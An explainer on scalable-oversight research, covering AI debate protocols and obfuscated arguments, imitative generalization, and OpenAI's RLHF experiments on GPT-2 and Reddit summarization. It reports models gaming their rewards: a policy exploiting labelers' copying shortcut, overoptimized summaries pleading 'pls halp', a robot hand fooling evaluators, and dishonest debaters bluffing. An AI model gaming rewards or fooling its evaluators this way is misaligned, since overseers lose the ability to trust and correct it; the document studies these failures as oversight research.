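Barnes and Christiano thought the limit to MA had caused serious trouble in their experiments, even though MA is a large class that includes every problem in NP. An expert is often right to be 90% confident in an answer, but is much less often able to write down, in a reasonable time, an argument that justifies this confidence and that a layperson could verify at every step. Debate might still help people check arguments too long for them to follow unaided, but only if those arguments were small compared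 with the computation used in training, or robust enough that a few mistakes wouldn't overturn them.

### The same problem in amplification

Iterated amplification can go wrong in the same way, even though it has no opponent. The equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a bad decomposition, which includes subquestions the model can't answer. Suppose a person tried to find out whether RSA-2048 has factors by asking about one range of numbers at a time. Each copy of the model could reply that there is probably none in its range. Every reply would be reasonable, but the combined answer would be wrong. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that people can't always distinguish this from a good decomposition with a right answer without unpacking the entire tree of subquestions.

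The parallel was part of the reason for studying debate. Barnes told Filan that she mostly didn't expect to train AI systems by debate, and she thought the same was true of Christiano. She said the eventual method would probably look more like amplification, but debate was easier to test with people. An amplification tree with 30 questions needs 30 people who each know only their own part, while a debate needs two debaters and a judge. She expected a winning dishonest strategy in debate to correspond to a problem in amplification. Irving was more inclined than Barnes to think that people would use debate itself.

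### Learning the prior

Barnes and Christiano distinguished knowing something by reasoning step by step from knowing it by generalising from data. Debate is suited to the first. If a model relies on a rule of thumb because it worked on millions of examples, it can defend the rule in a debate only by claiming that it worked on the first half of the data and on the second half, and letting the opponent challenge one of those claims. Neither debater is likely to remember the examples well enough to argue this way.

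Christiano had been thinking about this gap since the summer. In *Learning the prior* (paulfchristiano, 2020), he considered a model that has learned from one set of questions with known answers, $D$, and must now answer a different set, $D^*$. For example, $D$ might be forecasts from the past few years and $D^*$ questions about the years to come. How the model extends what it learned depends on its prior, meaning which explanations it favours before seeing any data. A neural network's prior depends on technical details of its training and may be nothing like a thoughtful person's. Christiano had come to see this as a safety problem and wanted to use the person's prior instead.

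Barnes, who called the idea imitative generalization, explained it to Filan with photographs of dogs. In the training photographs every husky stands on snow, so a network may learn that a snowy picture shows a husky, and then fail to recognise a husky on grass. The people available to help know what dogs are but have never learned the breeds. Instead of training a network to label the photographs, the method searches for a guidebook, $z$, that helps these people label them:

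$$z^* = \arg\max_z \Big[ \log P_H(z) + \sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log P_H(y \mid x, z) \Big]$$

The first term is how plausible people find the guidebook before they see any evidence. The second is how much probability they give to the correct label $y$ of each photograph $x$ when they follow the guidebook. A guidebook that identifies huskies by snow and one that describes a big, fluffy, wolf-like dog do equally well on the second term, but the snow guidebook does worse on the first because people find it odd to define a breed by its background. People then use the better guidebook to label a sample of the new photographs, and a model learns to imitate those labels. The model never has to generalize to a new kind of photograph, and people can check any of its answers.

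Human judgment therefore sets the standard throughout. Christiano stressed that the final model is optimised only to predict what a person with the guidebook would say, never to predict the underlying data. For anything harder than the dog example, the guidebook would be much too long for one person to use without amplification or debate. But it would let debates end without anyone going through the data again, because a debater who prefers energy to forces could point to what the guidebook says about such problems.

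It remained a proposal. The guidebook has to contain everything a neural network could have learned and still make sense to people, and a text covering what DeepMind's protein-folding system AlphaFold has learned would be hopeless to write or read. One hypothesis that always fits the data is "do whatever this large network does", which would leave the researchers relying on a network they don't understand. Barnes suggested making the guidebook a network with notes on what each part detects, but this would require much better methods for understanding networks than existed. Christiano conceded that a competitive guidebook, which he called $z$, would have to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network", and that this might only restate the original problem.

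One reader raised a different objection. If a model trains on $N$ answers and then gives $10N$ more, it could give a catastrophic answer with probability $1/(10N)$ each time. It would probably get through training unnoticed and still cause a disaster later. Christiano agreed that his method guarantees only good behaviour on average, and that rare failures would need a separate solution. His later work at ARC took up the broader question of how to get a model to report what it knows.

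### Writing out the whole argument

Other researchers tried to repair debate itself. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras considered only arguments short enough to write down and worked out how well debate could handle them. They treated human judgment as an oracle, a source that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. Suppose a person could verify an answer by following instructions that take $T$ steps, some of which require judgment, such as deciding whether a scientific study has clear flaws. Alice writes out all $T$ steps and predicts what a person would decide at each. Bob looks for a wrong step, and a person checks only the one he picks.

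The human work stays the same however large $T$ is. The honest debater needs only about $T \log T$ steps of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. "Doubly efficient" refers to these two limits on work and computation. Bob can find the false step because Alice has written everything down in a form that people can judge, and he can predict their judgments as well as she can.

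The drawback is that Alice has to produce the full argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that writes software. The model would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any criticism in advance. A model may also have learned shortcuts that solve a problem in $t$ steps when the version people can follow takes $t^{100}$ steps, which is too many to ever write out.

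In 2024 Brown-Cohen and Irving considered letting Bob test whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two large primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the product. He knows the factors, so he would catch her if she bluffed. But he needs test questions with known answers that Alice can't distinguish from the real ones. For some problems, producing such questions is too hard, and the researchers couldn't make the idea work in general.

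### Putting a number on the doubt

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras published in June 2025, no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is. At the start, Alice answers a yes-or-no question and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
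2. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
3. If these imply a different probability for the original claim, Alice gains points in proportion to the gap, provided she predicted its direction. She loses points if she predicted the wrong direction.
4. Alice picks one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's new probabilities. The points at stake grow each round, so an honest Alice who catches Bob late can recover everything she lost earlier.

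Suppose Alice divides a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater has any idea which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is 90% likely to be true. His position is consistent, since one false subclaim is enough to undermine the conclusion. The subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so his probability for it is off by only 0.1. If she divides that subclaim in the same way, he is off by at most 0.01. She gains very little because she doesn't know where he is wrong either.

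But Bob can give the same answer to a sound argument. If all 1,000 steps of a proof are correct, a dishonest Bob can claim that one of them is wrong and that each is 99.9% likely to be true. An honest Alice then has almost nothing to correct. The protocol therefore works only if she can find a stable argument, one in which small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most $\rho\varepsilon$ of changing.

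Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug judged by a majority of studies, where two-thirds of the studies support it. To overturn the majority, a sixth of all the studies, or a quarter of the supporting ones, would have to be wrong, so $\rho$ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of its ten steps, $\rho$ is 10.

The theorem assumes that honest arguments are stable and that Alice can correctly answer every subquestion in them. Under these assumptions, an honest Alice can guarantee herself an expected score of at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate with $d$ levels, whatever Bob does. If Alice is often wrong, Bob always has a strategy that keeps her average score below this. This second result doesn't require stability. The protocol rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

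The result has several limitations. Bob's strategy is a response to one particular Alice, and it works on average over many questions, so he may lose on some. The bound on his computation grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion. The proof shows that a good strategy exists, but the procedure that constructs it needs the true answers at every step, so training would have to find the strategy another way.

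The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are co-authors on the corrected version of July 2026.

### How much this resolves

In 2025, Barnes was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should greatly change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She thought the title was a little misleading and expected the authors to change it. The corrected version keeps the title, although in the abstract the authors claim only to "mitigate" the problem. Jacob Pfau of the UK AI Security Institute asked her to explain, wondering whether she had always seen the difficulty as one of accepting true arguments, or whether she thought Bob's strategy in the proof took too much computation to matter.

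She replied that it had always been the former. A judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting anything that might be obfuscated, but the problem in the 2020 post was how to tell good long arguments from bad ones. She didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in that post. The primality proof and the factoring argument are both unstable, but mathematicians have concepts that let them quickly decide whether a lemma in the proof is right. She hoped for a protocol that could use this difference, or for evidence that obfuscated arguments are rare in practice.

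Barnes has the stronger argument on her own question, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already written that their paper offered one route to stable arguments without settling whether most questions have them. They did prove that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence for a claim. This condition fits much of empirical science better than it fits mathematics, and they suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use debate for the rest. A judge would still need a way to tell whether the evidence is independent, because ten studies that share one faulty dataset are no more robust than a single study.

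Pfau was more interested in efficiency. Current models already apply much of what they learn on checkable tasks to questions that are harder to check, and he thought the practical value of debate depends on how efficiently it can make this transfer more reliable. Both sides wanted better experiments. Researchers at the institute thought most studies since 2020 had been too small or too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

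### A limit on what better rules can do

Three of the people who worked on the corrected theorem, together with Brown-Cohen, soon found a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Alice divides her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once, or pick a subclaim at random for the next round. The structure of the argument determines his odds of picking each one, so he never has to know which subclaims are false.

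Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers in a field support her claim, and that the majority decides. If she is wrong about the majority, at least a quarter of the papers she counts don't support her, and Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one. If she says that 50 papers out of 99 support her, a single miscounted paper would overturn the result. Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules let him reject the argument instead. In general, he catches a lie with probability at least $1/\rho$ at each level, or $\rho^{-d}$ over $d$ levels.

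| How the subclaims support the conclusion | $\rho$ | Minimum chance of catching a lie in one debate with three levels |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, two-thirds in favour | 4 | 1 in 64 |
| Ten subclaims, all of them necessary | 10 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Majority vote, 50 of 99 in favour | 50 | 1 in 125,000 |

With $\rho = 4$, about 190 repetitions are enough to catch a lie 95% of the time. The second row describes the thousand-step argument with one flaw, where the protocol does no better than checking one step at random.

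Honesty is now the best strategy for each debater on every question, regardless of what the other does. This is a clear improvement on prover-estimator debate, where Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, and it should make training more stable. But the new protocol handles the same class of problems as the old one. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that uses human judgment only by asking questions and reading the answers can reliably judge such an argument with fewer than roughly $\rho^d$ questions. Within this mathematical model, that proves Barnes and Christiano's 2020 claim that people could trust only arguments small or robust enough for a random search to find the flaws.

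To do better, researchers would have to drop one of the model's assumptions. In complexity theory, protocols become much more powerful when the verifier can examine how a computation works as well as ask for its results. But Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment. They find it more promising to exploit the fact that Alice's abilities are limited too, which was also the idea behind Bob's test questions in 2024.

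Researchers have hardly begun to address the problem in experiments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to use their protocol to train language models, and expect that training would require a looser version than the one in their proof. Kenton and colleagues improved a model's performance on competition mathematics by training it with debate, but they leave for future work the "fuzzy" tasks, where answers can't be checked automatically and nobody could tell that an obfuscated argument had won.

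## Fine-tuning GPT-2 on human preferences

Debate and amplification both need models that can ask and answer questions in ordinary language, but the group's first work on human preferences involved only simulated robots and Atari games. In November 2018 Ziegler told Wiblin and Harris that these were "toy tasks" and that the team didn't care about making agents do backflips. About four people on the safety team were working on natural language by then. Christiano had tried working with language in mid-2017 with Radford's help, but their prototype used an older kind of language model and didn't look promising enough to scale up. Ziegler thought it would take a while to get the ideas working with language, so he wanted to start as early as possible.

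People can also use language to ask for things that are hard to express as a formula. Researchers who trained models to summarise by reinforcement learning often used a score called ROUGE as the reward. ROUGE counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person, so a false summary can score well. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) gives "don't lie" as an example of a rule that researchers could include in training by using human judgments.

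The model was a version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of that year, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network).

### From four samples to a reward

For each piece of text, GPT-2 wrote four possible responses, and a labeler hired through Scale AI picked the best. Showing four at once made better use of the time the labeler spent reading the text. Ziegler and colleagues had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but good labelers used the scale differently from one another, and their ratings drifted as the model's writing changed. When many ratings were 7 or 8, a careless labeler could also pass the quality checks with a simple strategy.

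The reward model started as a copy of the language model, because it had to understand text, with a new final layer that produced a single number $r(x,y)$ for response $y$ to text $x$. If the labeler picked response $y_b$, training reduced this loss:

$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x,y_i)}}\right]$$

The fraction is the reward model's predicted chance that the labeler would pick $y_b$. If the reward model gives $y_b$ a score of 1 and the other three 0, the predicted chance is about 48% and the loss is 0.74. If the score of $y_b$ rises to 3, the chance rises to 87% and the loss falls to 0.14.

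The policy was another copy of GPT-2, trained on two million text-and-response pairs with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small. The researchers also tried using one network as both policy and reward model, hoping this would keep the reward model strong enough to resist exploitation. They couldn't get this to work, because the reward model had at most 60,000 labels and overfitted when trained on them repeatedly.

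To check the method, the researchers replaced the labelers with a program that had learned to recognise positive Amazon reviews. A policy trained on 20,000 to 60,000 of the program's choices scored nearly as well as one trained directly on the program's scores.

### The KL penalty

A policy trained only to raise its score will find text that scores well and makes no sense. In the Amazon test, one such policy wrote "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" To prevent this, Ziegler and colleagues charged the policy for moving away from the model it started as. They wrote $\pi$ for the policy and $\rho$ for the original model, and trained on this reward:

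$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

The logarithm is large when the policy is much more likely than the original model to write $y$. Its average over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the original model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for this divergence.

Suppose a sensible response has a reward-model score of 1.5 and happy gibberish has a score of 3. The policy has become twice as likely to write the sensible response and a billion times as likely to write the gibberish. The natural logarithms of these ratios are 0.69 and 20.7.

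| $\beta$ | $R$ for the sensible response | $R$ for the gibberish | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 3.00 | Gibberish |
| 0.03 | 1.48 | 2.38 | Gibberish |
| 0.1 | 1.43 | 0.93 | Sensible response |

The policy that maximizes this reward gives each response its original probability multiplied by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A response that GPT-2 would almost never write therefore needs a very high score to become common.

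The penalty also keeps the policy's writing varied and close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on. In the style tasks, it was also part of the goal, because labelers judged only style and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

They set $\beta$ at 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. For the style tasks they let it vary, because two runs with the same $\beta$ could end up at very different distances from the original model. A simple controller raised $\beta$ when the policy had moved too far and lowered it when it had not moved far enough. The target divergence was 10 for positive writing and 6 for descriptive writing. At a divergence of 10, text written by the policy is typically about 22,000 times as likely under the policy as under the original model.

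The KL penalty is still a typical part of RLHF, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). But *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it "a last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage from a faulty reward without correcting the reward. It also cites recent projects that trained models to reason without any KL penalty. One of them computed the reward with fixed rules, so there was no learned reward model to exploit and less reason to stay close to the original model. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) found that some ways of estimating the penalty push training in a slightly wrong direction, and that models trained without this bias performed better.

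### Four tasks

Two of the tasks were about style. The policy read a short excerpt from a book and continued it for about a sentence, and labelers picked the most "positive and happy" continuation in one task and the most "vividly descriptive" in the other. Labelers preferred the policy trained on 5,000 labels per task to the original model 88% of the time for positive writing and 86% for descriptive writing. Using 20,000 labels gave no clear improvement. For positive writing, labelers also preferred the policy trained on human choices to one trained on the Amazon program's sentiment scores 77% of the time.

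The other two tasks were to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset and news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each used up to 60,000 labels. The researchers compared the resulting policy with several alternatives, including a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned to imitate summaries written by people. Three labelers judged each pair of summaries, and the majority decided which was better.

| Alternative | Policy preferred, Reddit | Policy preferred, news |
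|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 96% | 91% |
| GPT-2 trained by imitation | 97% | 80% |
| GPT-2 trained by imitation, then on human preferences | 80% | 74% |
| Summaries written by people | 96% | 84% |
| First three sentences of the text | 45% | 40% |

The last row suggests that the labelers weren't judging what the researchers cared about, which makes the fourth row a less remarkable result for a 2019 model than it would otherwise be. Copying the first three sentences takes no understanding, yet labelers preferred it to the trained policy. In a separate comparison, they also preferred it to the human summaries 97% of the time for Reddit posts and 89% for news. The ranking by ROUGE was different, with the trained policy below the model trained by imitation alone.

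### Summaries that were mostly copied

Ziegler and colleagues called the fine-tuned policy a "smart copier". It mostly copied whole sentences from the text, although nothing in its design required copying, and it was selective about which parts it copied. Its summaries of Reddit posts began with the post's first three words 28.3% of the time, but only 0.2% of the time when the post opened with a word such as "hi" or "okay". This selectivity may not have come from the human feedback, since the original GPT-2 also skipped such openings.

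Copying had one advantage, which was accuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model on each dataset and counted those containing only claims the text supported.

| Model | Sentences copied, Reddit | Sentences copied, news | Accurate out of 30, Reddit | Accurate out of 30, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 4% | 8% | 6 | 6 |
| Imitation | 3% | 16% | 8 | 19 |
| Imitation, then human preferences | 6% | 30% | 11 | 20 |
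| Human preferences only | 71% | 98% | 26 | 29 |

The models that wrote their own sentences often swapped people's names or combined several sentences into a false statement. Labelers had instructions to penalize information that wasn't in the text, but no instructions about copying. Before fine-tuning, GPT-2 already copied occasionally. Its copied summaries were accurate, so labelers picked them, and training made copying more common. By this account, the labelers followed their instructions, which were incomplete.

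That doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to the human summaries, which the researchers found accurate and better at conveying the overall message. OpenAI concluded that labelers wanted to work quickly and used the shortcut "if the summary copies, then select it". Labelers could easily recognise a copied sentence, but they had to read the text closely to check a paraphrase. The researchers inferred the shortcut from the pattern of choices. It fits the results well, but they couldn't say how much of the copying came from the shortcut and how much from the instructions.

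In 2017 a robot hand had fooled its evaluators by appearing to grasp an object. With the summaries, labelers could see exactly what they were judging, and with more time and better instructions they could probably have judged it properly. The model's work wasn't yet too hard for people to check, but the consequence for training was the same, because the reward model learned the judgments people actually made and the policy then improved at satisfying them. Testing the policy with the same labelers couldn't reveal the problem. Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous" and published samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

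*The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) describes how Hugging Face, a company that maintains widely used AI software, tried to reproduce the work. Its learning curves on the style tasks closely matched the originals, though part of OpenAI's data was corrupted or lost and the team had to substitute similar texts. Summarisation was much harder to reproduce. One run took almost four days, or about $3,000 at the listed price, and although the reward rose, the policy didn't become a smart copier. This doesn't cast much doubt on the original finding, because OpenAI's main summarisation runs collected labels throughout training, while the code it released only supported training on labels collected in advance. It does suggest that the outcome was sensitive to details of the training.

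### Collecting labels while the policy trains

A reward model trained only on samples from the original GPT-2 may score text inaccurately once fine-tuning has changed how the policy writes. For summaries, the researchers therefore used online collection, in which labelers keep judging new samples as the policy changes. The system retrained the reward model 19 times during a run and paused policy training whenever labeling fell too far behind.

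Collecting labels during training helped with summaries but made no difference to the style tasks. Labelers preferred the online policy 64% of the time for Reddit posts and 65% for news over a policy trained on 60,000 labels collected in advance. Ziegler and colleagues warned that their runs varied a lot and were expensive to repeat with human labelers, so the corresponding gap in ROUGE scores might be mostly noise.

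Collecting labels during training was difficult in practice. Labels had to come back within about 30 minutes, and an error in any part of the system stopped everything. The parts were also hard to work on separately, so the researchers often had to switch to stored labels to find a fault. By the time Scale identified a bad worker, some of that person's labels might already have been used to train the reward model, and the team often discovered a drop in label quality only after the run had finished.

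Scale's usual quality checks were also poorly suited to the task. Scale mixed in test questions on which several trusted labelers had agreed, and dropped workers who did poorly on them. But the test questions used text from the original GPT-2, so as the policy's writing changed, workers could in principle tell them apart from the real questions.

Even careful people disagreed about which response was best. Two researchers picked the same response out of four about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a Scale labeler agreed only around 40% of the time. Random choices would match 25% of the time. One summary might leave out a main point while another contained a small error, and people weighed these faults differently. Ziegler and colleagues suggested asking labelers to describe a problem with a summary or propose a correction, since people who disagree about which fault is worst may still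 agree that each fault is real. They also planned to collect labels in large batches between rounds of training, which would leave time to check them. The group changed its labeling process for its next paper on summaries.

### The reversed reward

During one run for positive writing, a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to write what people liked least. Reversing all of $R$ would usually produce gibberish, because the policy would also gain by drifting away from normal language. But the same mistake reversed the sign of the KL penalty too, and the two reversals cancelled out for that term. In effect, the policy trained on

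$$-r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

and learned to write fluent text with the lowest possible score. The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. The policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the text it had to continue. Ziegler and colleagues described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

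The later forum post *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* cites the incident as the kind of error that could lead a powerful AI system to cause something worse than human extinction. The model in the incident was far less capable. It wrote single sentences, and anyone who read them would have seen the fault at once. But the KL penalty and the labelers' clear instructions, which normally improved the policy, both made the reversed policy worse.

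The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when the run was over. They suggested a mechanism like the Andon cord in Toyota's factories, which lets any worker stop the production line, so that a labeler who saw something badly wrong could halt training.

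## Learning to summarize from human feedback

The "smart copier" of 2019 had learned to do what its labelers rewarded, which wasn't what the researchers wanted. In its next project, the Reflection team worked on summaries again with the same method, but changed how it collected judgments and what it trained. Stiennon and colleagues reported the results in September 2020.

### What the team changed

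The team sent labelers large batches of summaries, so labelers no longer had to keep pace with a policy in training. The team then trained a new reward model on every label collected so far, trained a policy against it, and included summaries from that policy in later batches. It trained four generations of reward models this way, the first on about 10,800 comparisons and the last on 64,832. The researchers had no systematic plan for which models to sample from and chose whatever seemed best at the time.

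The team also worked much more closely with the labelers. OpenAI hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour rather than by the summary, which removed one reason to rush. New labelers practised on a shared set of comparisons and learned which summary the researchers had picked and why. They could then ask questions in a chat room or discuss disagreements on video calls. The team dropped the weakest performers.

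The models had 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters, up from 774 million in 2019. Each policy started from a model already trained to imitate people's summaries.

The last change was to use separate networks for writing summaries and estimating their reward. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm, needs a running estimate of the reward a half-written summary will eventually get, so that it can identify which words turned out better than expected. In 2019 a single network did both, and early in training, corrections to the estimate could damage its ability to write. Using two networks took more memory but reached a higher reward in a direct comparison.

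### Posts and judgments

The summaries came from Reddit, where people often end a long post with a short "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"). The team kept 123,169 of roughly 3 million posts, all with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens. Almost two-thirds of the posts they kept were about relationships or dating. The team avoided training on news because an article's first three sentences already summarize it so well.

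Before seeing a post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean. This exposed ambiguities they might have missed after reading the post. They then rated, on a nine-point scale, how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. Their instructions listed six qualities in rough order of importance, starting with whether the summary captured the essence of the post.

In comparisons between summaries by one model, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. The margins of error overlap, so the two rates may not differ. Across all the training data, the team estimated that labelers and researchers agreed about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

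Much of the remaining disagreement was probably legitimate. In one post, a woman whose mother had left when she was 14 dreaded crying in front of her future mother-in-law while trying on wedding dresses. One summary covered most of her worries but wrongly described her as unsure whether to try on dresses. The other was accurate but mentioned only the crying and the offence it might cause. Four labelers chose the first and three chose the second. When researchers discussed such cases, their agreement rose to about 95%. Discarding the less confident labels generally made the reward model worse, so the team kept them.

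### The pairwise loss

The reward model gives a score $r(x,y)$ to summary $y$ of post $x$. If the labeler preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss for that comparison is

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into the predicted chance that a labeler prefers $y_w$. Suppose the reward model gives the preferred summary 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the predicted chance is 82%, and the loss is 0.20. If the labeler had chosen the other summary, the loss would have been 1.70, and training would have moved the two scores closer together and eventually reversed their order.

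This is the 2017 formula for comparing two clips of a robot, applied to text. Only differences matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The team fixed the zero point by making the average score of the human-written summaries zero. (The conference version of the paper leaves out the minus sign.)

Doubling the number of comparisons used to train the reward model raised its accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8. The 6.7-billion-parameter version, trained on all the comparisons, predicted labelers' choices almost as well as another labeler could. It was also sensitive to small but important changes. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, it scored the correct version higher 97% of the time.

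When people improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. The smaller reward model also favored requests for advice. On posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for help, adding "What should I do?" to a summary raised its score about two-thirds of the time. This is probably because most of the model's training posts came from forums where people do ask for advice.

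### Results on Reddit

The team measured each model by how often labelers preferred its summary to the one the post's author had written. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback was preferred 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times as large trained only to imitate people's summaries. The 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback reached about 70%.

Part of that last figure is due to length. Labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write up to the length limit. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted labelers' choices based on which model wrote each summary and how the lengths compared. At equal lengths, the estimated win rate fell to about 65%. Length also explained about a third of the gap between feedback and imitation at this model size.

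The largest gains were in coverage, or how much of the important information a summary includes. One post came from a woman with two jobs who had forgotten to tell one boss about her hours at the other, so she got no shifts that week. The imitation model wrote that she had been scheduled "for the wrong week". The feedback model of the same size correctly wrote that she hadn't been scheduled. Labelers gave the imitation model's summary 3 out of 7, the feedback model's 5, and the woman's own 6.

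The 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model copied slightly less from the posts than the imitation model did. It scored 46% against 49% on a measure of how many word pairs a summary shares with the post in the same order.

Beating the original summaries is less impressive than it sounds, because Reddit users write TL;DRs quickly for one another. Labelers gave these summaries a perfect score only 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the larger feedback model. OpenAI said that its models had probably not reached human level. The labelers who judged the results also came from the pool that had supplied the training comparisons, which gave a policy trained on their preferences an advantage. The later InstructGPT project checked for this with labelers who had produced no training data, and they preferred its models at about the same rate as the labelers who had.

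### Transfer to news articles

The researchers then had the Reddit-trained models summarize news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, without further training. Labelers scored the summaries from 1 to 7.

| Source of the summary | Average score | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B model, imitation on Reddit | 4.41 | 127 |
| 6.7B model, human feedback on Reddit | 5.25 | 175 |
| 6.7B model, imitation on news | 5.40 | 300 |
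| Human-written summaries | 5.54 | 314 |
| T5, an 11B Google model trained on news | 5.92 | 316 |
| First three sentences of the article | 6.23 | 475 |

The model had evidently learned something about summarizing in general from feedback about relationship posts. Its summaries scored almost as well as those of a model of the same size trained on news, though they were little more than half as long.

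The bottom row repeats a result from 2019, when labelers had also preferred an article's first three sentences to summaries written by people. This time the researchers read the labelers' explanations for the 20 articles, out of 143, where the opening sentences had scored at least three points higher. In 13 of these cases, the human summary left out a key point, often because its writer assumed that readers had seen the headline. In 10, it included information that wasn't in the article. The researchers mostly agreed with the labelers. The news summaries were poor examples to imitate, and some of the labeling that had looked bad in 2019 may have been sound.

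### Overoptimization

Overoptimization means pushing a policy to score so highly on a reward model that people like its outputs less. Stiennon and colleagues set out to measure when this happens:

1. They took an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model and left it unchanged.
2. They trained several policies against it, each with a different KL penalty, so that some moved further from the starting model than others. With penalties of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, the policies ended up at divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19, and the most extreme policy reached about 250.
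3. For each policy, they worked out how often the reward model expected labelers to prefer its summaries to the human-written ones.
4. They asked labelers to make the same comparisons, and plotted both win rates against the divergence.

At first, the labelers' preference for the summaries and the reward model's prediction of it rise together. Then the labelers' preference flattens and drops while the prediction stays high, and by the end a higher predicted score goes with a worse summary. The most extreme policy summarised a post by a man hoping to take up gymnastics as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and continued in that style for several lines. Its summaries still gave the rough gist of each post, but nearly all of them described somebody as stubborn and ended with a plea such as "pls halp". The policy was trained against a reward model of the smaller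 size, which tended to overrate requests for advice, and it had probably learned to exploit this.

The researchers could not tell from the reward model's scores when further training began to make the summaries worse. They found that point by having labelers judge the summaries. For this task, OpenAI found a rough guide: the best summaries had about the same predicted reward as the top 1% of human-written ones. The final policies, trained against better reward models, ended at divergences of 18 and 14.

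A better reward model delays the decline in quality. The researchers optimised for ROUGE, the older score based on shared words, without training a policy. They generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) later fitted a formula to the curve. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its choices. With reinforcement learning, the gold score follows $d(a - b\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, so the score rises and then falls as $d$ grows. The constants $a$ and $b$ change smoothly with the size of the reward model, so the peak can be predicted. In their experiments,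 the KL penalty helped no more than stopping training early.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data as a variable in the scaling law. A policy's maximum gain grows roughly with $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the divergence allowed. By this law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum gain by only about 40%.

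### The cost, and what the reviewers thought

Collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' work and a great deal of the researchers' time. Training the 6.7-billion-parameter policy took about 320 GPU-days.

The team could have paid the same labelers to spend the same number of hours writing good summaries, then trained a model to imitate them, but it decided that this would cost too much. The imitation models it did test had learned from summaries by ordinary Reddit users, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of learning from comparisons from the benefit of using careful labelers.

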